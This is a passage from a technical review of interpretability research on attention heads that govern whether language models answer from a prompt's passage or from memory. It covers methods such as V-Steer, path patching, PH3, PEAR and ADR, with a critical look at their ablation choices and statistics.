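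One response to this problem is to choose heads separately for each prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* does this for conflicts between a system instruction, which should take priority, and a user's instruction. Its method, V-Steer, uses direct logit attribution to find heads through which the user's instruction contributes more to the first output token than the system instruction does. In those heads, it enlarges the value vectors from the system instruction and shrinks the ones from the user's instruction. On one set of conflicts, this raised the share of answers that followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, and on another set from 4.9% to 92.0% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Both instructions are in the prompt in these tests, so the results do not show that the method would work against a memorised fact.

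### Tracing relevance back through every layer

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) scored heads with a method that also counts a head's effects through later layers. It studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are newer and larger than Pythia-1.4b. The prompts contained real passages instead of a single sentence.

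Their method starts with the answer's logit and works backwards, dividing it among the components that produced it. Each component's share is its relevance. In the simplest case, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output with a relevance of 4, they receive relevances of 3 and 1. The method repeats this division at each earlier layer, with special rules for operations such as normalisation. A head can therefore receive relevance for output that an MLP turns into the answer several layers later.

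The relevance of a head is the sum of the positive relevances of all the numbers in its output vectors, over every token. For each head, the researchers then compared two situations:

$$D = \text{average relevance}_{\text{with passage}} - \text{average relevance}_{\text{no passage}}$$

The first average uses the relevance for a false answer contained in the passage. The second uses the relevance for the correct answer when there is no passage, and includes only questions that the model gets right from memory. The 100 heads with the highest *D* form the context group and the 100 with the lowest form the parametric group. Llama and Mistral have 1,024 heads each, and Gemma has 672.

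This method does not count negative relevance, so it can miss suppressing heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues noticed several heads with inhibitory effects but left them for later work.

In Llama, removing 20 heads from the relevant group cut recall (the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output) by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads made almost no difference. The researchers chose the heads using questions from one dataset, and the effects carried over to a second dataset of trivia questions.

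They also removed heads while the passage contradicted the model's memory:

| | None removed | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Context group removed: recall of the true answer** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 24.1% | 35.1% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.3% | 27.7% | 20.3% | 9.2% |
| **Parametric group removed: recall of the passage's answer** | | | | |
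| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6% | 72.9% | 75.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.6% | 69.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Here restoring memory worked better than it had in Pythia. With 100 context heads removed, Mistral's recall of the true answer nearly reached the 46.3% it achieves with no passage. Making the models follow the passage brought smaller gains, at most 7 to 8 points, partly because they already followed it most of the time. These changes come only from removing heads, so they are clearer evidence of the heads' normal role than changes from reversing them would be. Removing more heads does not always help. Gemma ended up giving fewer true answers than before any heads were removed, and Mistral ended up giving fewer of the passage's answers.

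### Reading the question and fetching the answer

Removing the context group also reduced accuracy on questions with no passage, because some of its heads help the model understand the question. To separate these from the heads that copy answers from the passage, Kahardipraja and colleagues measured how much relevance each head drew from the words of the question and how much from the answer's words in the passage. They call heads that score highly on the question "task heads" and those that score highly on the answer "retrieval heads". Task heads are most active in the middle layers and retrieval heads in later ones. The parametric heads lie mostly in the early and late layers.

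Three experiments tested these roles, each using biographies of well-known people:

- **Task heads.** The researchers saved the outputs of 40 task heads from a prompt that asked about one person, then inserted them into another person's biography with no question attached. Llama answered the missing question with 95% recall, against 18% when they used random heads.
- **Parametric heads.** They saved the outputs of 50 parametric heads from the unfinished sentence "John Backus was born in" and inserted them into a question about the actress Helena Bonham Carter's occupation. Llama answered "computer scientist", which was Backus's occupation. Across many such pairs, recall of the first person's details was 39%, against 7% for random heads.
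- **Retrieval heads.** They hid a poem's title in a biography and forced 40 retrieval heads to attend to it. Llama reproduced the title with 93% recall, against 16% for random heads.

These are strong interventions. The researchers doubled the saved outputs in Llama and multiplied some of the retrieval heads' attention scores by 1,000 before the softmax. As with the coefficient of −0.7, the results show what the heads can make the model do, which may be more than they do on an ordinary prompt.

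Direct contributions can also help identify where an answer came from, even when they are a poor guide to what removing a head would do. The researchers trained a linear classifier on how much each retrieval head directly added to the logit of the chosen answer. In all three models, when given a random answer taken from the passage and a random answer taken from memory, the classifier scored the one from the passage higher at least 94% of the time.

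The finer division also has limits. In Gemma, some task heads rank on the parametric side, so heads that read the question are not always heads that use the passage. The task heads found with questions also failed to make the models translate. To get translation, Kahardipraja and colleagues had to repeat the search with a translation instruction, which gave a separate set of 15 heads.

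## Path patching and the removal of heads

Unlike direct logit attribution, path patching changes one head's output at a time and reruns the model with the other heads' outputs held fixed. Jin and colleagues used it to find the heads that most strongly suppress one of the two answers in a knowledge conflict, then set those heads' outputs to zero. They call the method PH3, short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing".

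### From activation patching to path patching

Path patching developed from activation patching, which inserts a component's output saved from one run of a model into another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and researchers save the outputs of its components. In the second, it reads "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but researchers replace one component's output with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries enough information to restore that answer.

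The swap can also go the other way, from the altered prompt into the original one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this tests whether the component is necessary for the original answer, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results when either of two heads can supply "Paris" alone. Disrupting one head then leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring one brings "Paris" back.

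In both versions, every later component can react to the swap. A head might change the answer itself or change what a later head reads, and ordinary activation patching gives the same result in both cases. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate the two. To measure a head's own effect on the answer, researchers proceed as follows:

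1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that lacks the information of interest, and save the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original prompt once more, giving the target head its output from the altered prompt and freezing all the other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs compute as usual.
4. Compare the answers' scores with those from the first run.

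The result includes the head's direct contribution to the residual stream and the effects of that contribution through later MLPs, but excludes any effect that passes through another head. With one more run, researchers can also measure the head's effect on a particular later head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths through a network.

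The drawback is cost. Each head needs its own run on each prompt, which means 1,200 runs per prompt in GPT-2 XL. Gradient scores are much cheaper, since one backward pass through the model covers every head. Jin and colleagues started with a score of this kind:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\,\right|$$

Here *h* is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a chosen answer. The gradient gives the effect of a very small change to the head, and the formula extends it in a straight line to the head's whole output. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose "London" leads "Warsaw" by 4 logits, and one head supplies 5 logits of that lead. Because the model already gives "London" a high probability, the formula estimates that removing the head will raise the loss on "London" by only 0.09. Removing it actually puts "Warsaw" ahead by 1 logit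 and raises the loss by 1.30. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the same general objection, that gradients describe a model only near its current state. Jin and colleagues switched to path patching for a different reason, arguing that a gradient mixes the target head's influence with that of other heads.

### Where the conflict arises

Before scoring heads, Jin and colleagues looked for the layers where the model's own answer and the answer from the prompt come together. They used questions about capitals that the model answered correctly on its own, and put a false statement before each one, such as "The capital of Poland is London." In the first test, described earlier, they switched off attention or MLPs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. The results pointed to attention in the middle and late layers.

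In a second test, the researchers turned each attention layer's output at the last token into scores for every word and checked whether the top-scoring word was the model's final answer. This happened far more often for attention layers than for MLPs, mostly in the second half of the model's 48 layers.

Jin and colleagues also cut the last token's attention to chosen words, nine layers at a time. The words "capital of" in the question mattered first, in early to middle layers, then the country's name in the question, and then the country and the false city in the statement. They therefore place the conflict in the middle and late layers, where some heads bring the memorised answer to the last token and others bring the answer from the prompt.

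In a variation with two statements, the prompt contained both the true capital and a false one, and GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time. Cutting attention showed that the model was now copying the true capital from the text instead of retrieving it through the country's name, so an answer that agrees with memory does not have to come from a memory head.

Nine layers of GPT-2 XL contain 225 heads, so these experiments could not single out individual heads. The researchers also ranked individual heads by gradient and compared the top 5% for each kind of answer. The top word in the memory heads' outputs was more often the memorised answer, while the top word in the context heads' outputs was more often the answer from the prompt.

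### How PH3 scores and removes heads

PH3 replaces the gradient ranking with path patching. To find heads that work against the prompt, the altered prompt has the special token for an unknown word in place of "London". The score of head *h* is

$$S_{\text{ctx}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P(\text{ctx}) - P(\text{mem})\big) - \big(P^{(h)}(\text{ctx}) - P^{(h)}(\text{mem})\big)\Big]$$

where *P* is an answer's probability in the original run and $P^{(h)}$ is its probability with head *h* swapped. Suppose "London" has a probability of 35% and "Warsaw" 55%, and the swap changes these to 50% and 40%. The lead of "London" goes from −20 points to +10, so the score is −20 − 10 = −30 points. The head was holding "London" back.

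PH3 ranks all the heads by this score and sets the outputs of the lowest few per cent to zero. To make the model rely on memory instead, it swaps the two answers in the formula and uses an altered prompt in which the unknown token replaces the country's name. Jin and colleagues chose the percentage for each model from six values between 1% and 15%, using 200 examples. For conflicts, 5% usually worked well, which is 60 heads in GPT-2 XL, whereas Yu and colleagues rescaled a single head.

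The altered prompt affects which heads can get a low score. A recall head that reads only "Poland" has nearly the same input whether or not the prompt mentions London, so swapping its output should change little. A suppressing head that reads "London" has nothing to suppress in the altered prompt, so swapping its output removes the suppression. PH3 may therefore make models follow the prompt largely by removing suppressing heads, although Jin and colleagues did not test this.

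Using an unknown-word token to corrupt the prompt could also distort the ranking. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the key word in a prompt with a similar word and adding random noise to it. The noise made some layers of GPT-2 XL look two to five times as important, and made a helpful head in GPT-2 small look harmful. An unknown-word token is less drastic than noise, but it is also an unusual input for the model in such a sentence.

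The other choice is to measure probabilities. Zhang and Nanda knew of two heads in GPT-2 small that make the right answer less likely. When they replaced words in the prompt with similar ones, a probability measure detected only one of these heads, while the logit difference detected both. This matters because PH3 has to find heads of this kind.

### Results on eight models

The table shows the results on the dataset of questions about capitals that Jin and colleagues used to score the heads. The two "after" columns come from separate interventions, each meant to promote a different kind of answer.

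| Model | Memory answers before | After promoting memory | Context answers before | After promoting context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 97.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 93.3% | 62.5% | 99.3% |
| OPT-1.3B | 40.5% | 95.0% | 59.5% | 97.0% |
| OPT-2.7B | 40.2% | 93.4% | 59.8% | 97.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 53.3% | 90.2% | 46.6% | 81.7% |
| Pythia-12B | 59.7% | 95.0% | 40.3% | 76.1% |
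| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3% | 98.1% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 60.6% | 86.3% | 39.4% | 92.1% |
| **Average** | **49.7%** | **93.7%** | **50.3%** | **88.8%** |

The gains in memory answers are the more surprising result, because Yu and colleagues could barely increase memory answers in Pythia-1.4b by strengthening one head. Removing many heads that oppose the memorised answer worked much better.

Jin and colleagues then tested the same heads on other material, including short documents that a language model had written from the false statements. LLaMA2-7B gave the documents' answer 4.0% of the time without PH3 and 73.4% of the time with it. PH3 failed on the same documents with Pythia-12B, where the rate fell from 35.4% to 33.3%.

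Results on other kinds of fact were also uneven. For questions about which continent a country is in, GPT-2 XL's context answers rose only from 58.5% to 66.7%. For questions about which country a city is in, the eight models' memory answers rose from 37.5% to 54.7% on average, a much smaller gain than on capitals. In OPT-1.3B, the attempt to promote context answers about continents instead reduced them from 80.8% to 44.1%. Memory answers also nearly disappeared, so more than half the outputs contained neither answer.

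Jin and colleagues conclude that PH3 finds universal memory and context heads. Their results show more transfer than Yu and colleagues found with their single head. But removing these heads left OPT-1.3B unable to give either answer about most continents, which should not happen if the heads are universal.

The last test was closer to ordinary use. The models answered 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with five retrieved passages for each question, at least one of them relevant. The paper reports that combining PH3 with an instruction to use the passages raised recall by an average of 6.2 points across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and OPT-2.7B. PH3 alone gained 4.8 points, and the instruction alone gained 2.4. Removing 3% of heads worked best in this test, while removing 5% eliminated about half of PH3's gain.

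### Comparison with simpler methods

Jin and colleagues compared PH3 with three alternatives. The first was a prompt that told the model which source to use. The second was context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the context and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores. The third removed heads in the same way as PH3 but chose them by gradient. Averaged over the eight models, the results on capitals were:

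| Method | Memory answers when promoting memory | Context answers when promoting context |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Prompt | 20.8% | 85.3% |
| Context-aware decoding | not applicable | 77.7% |
| Gradient selection | 72.1% | 55.5% |
| PH3 | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| PH3 and prompt | not tested | 98.4% |

Adding a sentence to the prompt was almost as effective as PH3 at making models follow the context, and much easier. The two worked best together. Context-aware decoding was sometimes better than PH3. With LLaMA2-13B on the rewritten documents, for example, it reached 98.8%, compared with 75.9% for PH3. But it runs the model twice for every word, while PH3 adds no computation once the heads are known.

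PH3's clearest advantage is in promoting memory. An instruction to ignore the context made the models follow the context more. In LLaMA2-13B, memory answers fell from 60.6% to 0.4%. The GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT and Pythia models in this test had no training in following instructions, which probably explains part of this failure. The comparison may differ for current chat models.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how removing heads affected the models' other abilities, and that the removed heads may have other functions, such as relating distant parts of a text. In GPT-2 XL, they removed one head in twenty and tested only question answering.

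### What removal proves

When PH3 removes 60 heads from GPT-2 XL, the model's answer switches from "Warsaw" to "London". This shows that the heads were necessary as a group for the answer "Warsaw" on that prompt. It does not show that each head was necessary, or that these heads retrieved the fact.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that removing components supports a claim about how that removal changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. It does not establish that these components are the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold on other prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues go further and treat the choice of prompts as part of the definition of the behaviour. They also warn that the average effect can look small when the effect on a few prompts is large, which may mean that the model handles those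 prompts differently.

A removal that changes nothing is also weak evidence. Wang and colleagues removed all three of the main heads that copy the right name in sentences about Mary and John, but the right name's lead fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Path patching would not show this, since it freezes the backup heads. PH3 therefore chooses heads while the later heads are frozen, but removes them while all the later heads can change in response. *Successor Heads* (2023) calls the effect of an unrestricted removal the total effect, to distinguish it from a head's direct effect.

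### Zero and mean ablation as evidence

The value that replaces a head's output, traditionally zero, can change the conclusion. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that Michel and colleagues introduced the method of setting the output to zero in 2019 and found that most of the 144 heads in BERT, an early Google model, contributed little to its performance. Wang and colleagues found this method noisy and used averages instead.

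Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes the information the head contributed about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also disrupt later layers, either by giving them signals that suggest a different prompt or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They call this second effect spoofing.

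To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant output that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, h = a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on prompt *x*, and $M(x;\, h = a)$ is its prediction when the head always outputs *a*. Zero is also a constant, so setting the head's output to zero deletes exactly as much information about the prompt as setting it to $a^*$, and any extra damage must come from spoofing.

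In GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John, replacing the median component with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So nearly nine tenths of that component's apparent importance under zero ablation was a side effect of the replacement. Zero ablation also ranked the components less accurately. Its ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking from swaps between matched prompts, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for the best constant. These figures come from one small model and one narrow task, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

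Jin and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero and did not report results from replacing them with their averages. OPT-1.3B may have produced outputs with neither answer because the removed heads were needed to name a continent, or because zeroing dozens of heads put the model in an unfamiliar state. Mean ablation of the same heads would help distinguish these explanations.

Using an average requires choosing which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. Similarly, an average over Poland prompts that all contain a false capital would preserve the information that the text has just stated a capital.

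Researchers also disagree about whether zero ablation or mean ablation is more useful. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because the model then needed more of its components to keep working. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studied heads in reasoning models, found that mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. It used zero ablation instead, and interpreted a large effect only as evidence that completely removing the heads impairs the model. A result is more convincing when both methods produce it.

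### Random heads and the language of the question

Removing any 60 heads might disrupt a model enough to change some answers, so the standard check is to remove the same number of random heads. Jin and colleagues used random heads when comparing the outputs of different heads, but they did not report removing them. They did remove heads chosen by a gradient-based method, using the same operation, and the effect was much smaller. This shows that the choice of heads mattered, but it does not show how much of the change would have occurred if 60 random heads had been removed.

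In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included random heads and used both kinds of ablation. They studied conflicts between two documents in different languages. In a typical case, the model received a Korean Wikipedia article containing a recent fact and an English article with an altered version of it. They asked the same question in Korean and in English. They kept only facts that were newer than the model's training data and that it could not supply unaided, so memory should have played little part.

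All eight of the tested models tended to give the answer from the document in the language of the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the French document's answer 81.5% of the time when the question was in French and 20.4% when it was in English. Across all the models and languages, the gap between the two rates averaged 55.7 percentage points.

Ki and colleagues looked for the heads responsible in three open models with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse. They scored heads by multiplying each head's output by its gradient, as in Jin and colleagues' first method, but kept the sign. A head scored highly if it favoured the Korean document's answer when the question was in Korean and the English document's answer when it was in English. They chose heads on a fifth of the articles' revisions and tested them on the rest, using only questions on which the models showed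 this preference. The gap on these questions averaged 60.3 points before they removed any heads.

| Heads removed | Chosen heads, zero | Chosen heads, mean | Random heads, zero | Random heads, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 58.1 |

Removing the eight chosen heads narrowed the gap by 4.8 points with both zero ablation and mean ablation. Removing random heads narrowed it by 1.3 points with zero ablation and 2.1 with mean ablation, so only about 3 points can be credited to the choice of heads. The difference was even smaller in some cases. In Qwen3, for example, setting two chosen heads to zero narrowed the gap by 2.8 points, while setting two random heads to zero narrowed it by 2.2.

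The two kinds of ablation differ more in their effect on the probability of the answer from the non-English document. In Llama 3.1, this probability differed by 29.9 points between the two question languages. Setting the eight heads to zero reduced the gap to 19.4 points, and replacing them with averages reduced it to 9.1. Yet both had almost the same effect on the answers Llama actually gave, which is possible because a head can shift probabilities considerably without changing which answer is most probable.

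Ki and colleagues averaged each head's output over the tokens of a single prompt, while most researchers average over many prompts. Their average can still contain information about the two documents, so replacing the head's output with it removes less information than ordinary mean ablation does.

Most of the chosen heads were in early to middle layers, such as layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32. The heads that Jin and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL were mostly in later layers. The two studies used different models, scoring methods and kinds of conflict, and some heads change role from one kind of conflict to another.

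A short round of fine-tuning worked far better than removing heads. Ki and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to raise the probability of the original fact when the question was in English, which reduced the average gap to 2.3 points. Llama answered 15.7% of English questions with the original fact at first, 22.4% after they replaced eight heads with averages, and 87.0% after training. The training needed examples with known correct answers, while head removal left the weights unchanged. The study did not try removing more than eight of Llama's 1,024 heads, so it does not show how much of the preference depends on attention heads.

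## Learning how much to scale each suppressing head

Yu and colleagues found a coefficient for their memory head by trying a range of values, and Jin and colleagues set dozens of heads to zero. Neither approach can find a separate coefficient for each of 30 heads, since testing every combination of just ten values per head would take 10³⁰ experiments. *PEAR* (Tan, Qian and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts all the coefficients together using gradient descent, the procedure used to train the model itself.

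The PEAR method first finds attention heads that hinder copying in an artificial task, then learns how much to scale each one. Its purpose is to help models make better use of retrieved documents in general, including documents in the middle of a long prompt, and it is not specific to knowledge conflicts.

### Finding heads with repeated random tokens

The artificial task is a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. If the string is "A B C D", the model reads "A B C D A B C" and should continue with "D". It can't rely on memorized facts because the string is random, so it has to find the earlier "C" and copy the token that came next. Tan and colleagues argue that answering from documents needs the same skills, so a head that hinders one task should hinder the other.

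They score each head in four steps:

1. Run the model on the sequence and save the logit of "D" at the second "C".
2. Average the head's output over all the tokens of the sequence.
3. Run the model again, with this average in place of the head's output at the second "C".
4. Divide the new logit of "D" by the old one and subtract 1.

In symbols, with π for the normal logit and π̃ for the logit after the replacement, the score is

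$$\Delta = \frac{\tilde{\pi}}{\pi} - 1$$

If the logit rises from 10 to 12, the score is 0.2, which means the head was lowering the logit for "D". If it falls from 10 to 7, the score is −0.3, which means the head was raising it.

The researchers used 200 sequences, repeated the search with strings of several lengths (10 to 50 tokens for Llama 2), and averaged the results. They kept the K highest-scoring heads, choosing K by looking for a group that clearly stood out. This gave 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, 22 in OPT-6.7B and 21 in Baichuan-13B-chat.

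Using a ratio of raw logits is questionable because a replacement that raised every logit equally would change the score without changing any probability. The score also depends on the starting value, so a rise from 20 to 22 scores only 0.1, although it improves the odds of "D" just as much as a rise from 10 to 12. Using the difference between the logits of "D" and a competing token would avoid both problems.

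Tan and colleagues call their procedure path patching. Path patching freezes the other heads, but they describe letting the rest of the model recompute after the replacement. A head can therefore score highly because of its effect on later heads.

They do not claim that all the selected heads work in the same way, and in OPT-6.7B the heads cannot, because seven of the 22 are in the first layer. Copy suppression of the kind found in GPT-2 small requires an earlier component to have predicted the word. Nothing comes before the first layer's heads, so these seven must lower the logit in some other way.

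### Training the coefficients

In the second stage, the researchers multiply each selected head's output by its own coefficient τ, which starts at 1. They freeze the model's weights, so in Llama 2 there are only 30 numbers to train. The training data are 500 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens and their repetition. With *n* = 50, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=n}^{2n-1} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i)$$

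The sum covers only the second half of each sequence, because the tokens in the first half are random and can't be predicted. The first term is also guesswork, since nothing in the sequence indicates that the repetition is about to start, but the other 49 terms reward copying.

Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each coefficient:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tau} = \sum_i h_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (\tau h_i)}$$

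Here $h_i$ is the head's output at token *i*. At τ = 1, this is closely related to the gradient score that Jin and colleagues tried first, but it keeps its sign. Training recalculates the gradient after each small step, so it doesn't have to extrapolate as far as that score did. Training also accounts for interactions between heads, because each coefficient's gradient depends on the current values of all the others.

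Once training ends, the researchers fold the coefficients into the model. If *z* is the head's weighted average of value vectors, then

$$\tau\,(W_O\, z) = (\tau\, W_O)\, z$$

So multiplying the head's slice of the output matrix by τ once, before the model runs, has the same effect as multiplying the head's output on every run. The model keeps the same size and speed. On three question-answering datasets, Llama 2 took an average of 0.88 seconds per question and 31.3 gigabytes of memory, with or without PEAR. A rival method, MoICE, in which each head selects among several ways of encoding word positions, took 3.94 seconds and 79.1 gigabytes.

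Folding also means that the same coefficients apply to every prompt, whatever documents it contains and whether or not it contains any.

When Tan and colleagues trained coefficients for 40 heads in Llama 2, most ended below 1, as expected for heads that hinder copying. But nine ended above 1, all for heads with relatively low scores, and forcing every coefficient to stay below 1 made the results worse. So some heads that looked harmful when changed alone were worth strengthening once the others had changed too. The researchers suggest that many heads with different functions jointly cause the suppression.

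Many of the coefficients also ended at exactly the same value because training used a 16-bit number format with only 128 steps between 0.5 and 1. Training with 32-bit numbers made no significant difference to the results.

### What PEAR gained

The researchers tested PEAR on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require information from several documents, and on Qasper, which asks about research papers on language processing. Llama 2's average exact match rose from 17.67% to 20.50%.

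All the scores on these datasets are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 questions per dataset. If so, PEAR raised the number of correct answers from 106 to 123 out of 600. Eleven of the 17 extra answers came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, four from MuSiQue and two from Qasper.

This is a small number of questions. The standard error of a score *p* on *N* questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

or 3.2 points for the original model's 29.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For the difference between the two averages, it comes to about 2.2 points if we treat the runs as independent. The gain of 2.83 points is only 1.3 times as large, so it could easily be chance.

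The runs were not independent, though, because they used the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The significance of the net gain of 17 depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 27 answers improved and 10 got worse, but the same gain would be unremarkable if 67 improved and 50 got worse. The gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if about 75 or fewer answers changed, and Tan and colleagues do not report how many did. PEAR's lead over the best rival, Attention Buckets, was 1 point, or six questions.

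A larger experiment gives better evidence. It used 2,655 questions, each with ten documents of which one contained the answer, and the researchers moved that document to five different positions. These are Llama 2's accuracies:

| Position of the right document | Original | With PEAR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 64.14% | 62.71% | −1.43 |
| 3rd | 65.95% | 67.01% | +1.06 |
| 5th | 64.97% | 68.32% | +3.35 |
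| 7th | 62.67% | 66.44% | +3.77 |
| 10th | 67.53% | 69.57% | +2.04 |
| **Average** | **65.05%** | **66.81%** | **+1.76** |

The biggest gains came when the right document was in the middle, where older models tended to overlook it. PEAR beat all three rival methods in every position except the first, where it did worse than all of them and the original model. That drop is probably not due to chance, because accuracy in the first position also fell when the researchers rescaled 10, 20 or 40 heads instead of 30. A single set of coefficients seems to have improved the model's use of later documents while worsening its use of the first, and the paper does not explain why.

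PEAR also raised average accuracy from 18.14% to 19.02% in OPT-6.7B and from 12.34% to 13.88% in Baichuan-13B, with gains in all five positions. Both models still answered most questions wrongly, even though the prompt contained the answer. If suppressing heads were the main reason for these errors, weakening them should have helped much more.

Tan and colleagues checked for damage to the model's knowledge using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. Llama 2's score fell from 45.81% to 45.41%. The fall is small enough to be chance, although all four groups of subjects declined a little. MMLU questions come without documents, so the test shows that the model kept its knowledge but doesn't show whether it would still use that knowledge to reject a false passage.

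The evidence that 30 is the best number of heads is thin:

| Heads rescaled | Average exact match, three datasets | Average accuracy, ten documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.67% | 65.05% |
| 10 | 19.00% | 65.79% |
| 20 | 19.50% | 66.15% |
| 30 | 20.50% | 66.81% |
| 40 | 19.17% | 66.21% |

On the three datasets, the best and worst values of K differ by nine questions out of 600. K = 30 also scores best on the larger test, which gives it some support, but the researchers compared the values on the same questions they used for the main results. All four values beat the original model, which is the more useful finding.

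The paper does not report the same training on 30 randomly chosen heads, so tuning any 30 heads to copy better might produce some of the same gain.

### A detection task made of sentences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same method, called attention head detection and reweighting (*ADR*), to Llama-2-7B-chat, Baichuan-13B-chat and PetroAI, an oil-and-gas model from their employer, PetroChina. ADR uses the same score, training settings and folding as PEAR, but the paper does not cite PEAR.

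The main difference is the artificial task. ADR's prompts are sentences filled with random words, with one of 14 stock clauses added to vary the length. In a made-up example, the lamp is in the river and the spoon is in the window, and the prompt ends with "the lamp is in the", which the model should complete with "river". This task resembles question answering more than repeating a random string does, because the model has to match the object to its place. The researchers kept only prompts that the model already completed correctly.

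They score each head by path patching, using a prompt with one of the two places changed. Their loss for training the coefficients covers only the last token, whereas PEAR's covers 50 tokens of each sequence.

ADR raised Llama 2's average exact match on the same three datasets from 18.5% to 26.83%, and Baichuan's from 5.5% to 9.83%. The researchers tested PetroAI on questions written from geological reports. With retrieved documents in the prompt, ADR raised its score on METEOR, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, from 39.5 to 64.2. The data are confidential, so outsiders can't check this large gain. The paper also concludes that ADR preserves what PetroAI learned in fine-tuning, but it reports no test of the rescaled model without documents.

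### Why ADR's larger gain is hard to trust

ADR's gain on Llama 2 is 50 more correct answers out of 600, if each dataset again has 200 questions. That is about 3.6 times the standard error even if we treat the runs as independent. Sampling error therefore doesn't plausibly explain the gain, but the way the researchers ran the tests might.

One sign of this is that the baseline varies between tables. The original Llama 2 averages 18.5% in the main comparison but 20.17% in two other tables, with different scores on every dataset. The paper does not explain this difference of ten questions, which is larger than ADR's lead over its closest rival. Measured from 20.17%, ADR's gain would be 6.67 points instead of 8.33.

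The rival methods also did far better than they had in PEAR's experiments, on the same model and datasets:

| Method applied to Llama-2-7B-chat | Tan and colleagues | *ADR* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.67% | 18.50% |
| Ms-PoE | 18.17% | 24.33% |
| Attention Buckets | 19.50% | 25.17% |
| MoICE | 18.50% | 25.83% |
| PEAR | 20.50% | not tested |
| ADR | not tested | 26.83% |

MoICE added 0.83 points in one paper and 7.33 in the other. The original model scored about the same in both, so a difference in question difficulty would not explain the gap. The timings differ even more, with the original Llama 2 taking 0.63 seconds per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA in PEAR's tests and about 15 seconds in ADR's, on the same type of GPU.

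The set-ups must have differed in some important way, possibly in the prompts or the length of the answers. Since four different methods all gained between 5.8 and 8.3 points, something unrelated to suppressing heads may have lowered the original model's score in ADR's main comparison. For instance, the model could have given correct answers in a form that exact match scores as wrong. ADR's lead over MoICE, which is 1 point or six questions, is therefore more informative than its gain over the original model.

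Removing some of ADR's 40 highest-scoring heads one at a time lowered accuracy, yet removing all 40 together raised the average from 20.17% to 23.17%. The researchers suggest that the heads depend on each other, which is plausible because backup heads can compensate for one missing head but not for many. But the falls could also be due to chance. Removing a head with no real effect on accuracy would still change a few answers, and in about half of such cases the score would happen to fall.

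The paper reports that rescaling 10 heads works best:

| Number of heads | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exact match | 20.17% | 24.17% | 22.33% | 23.83% | 23.17% |

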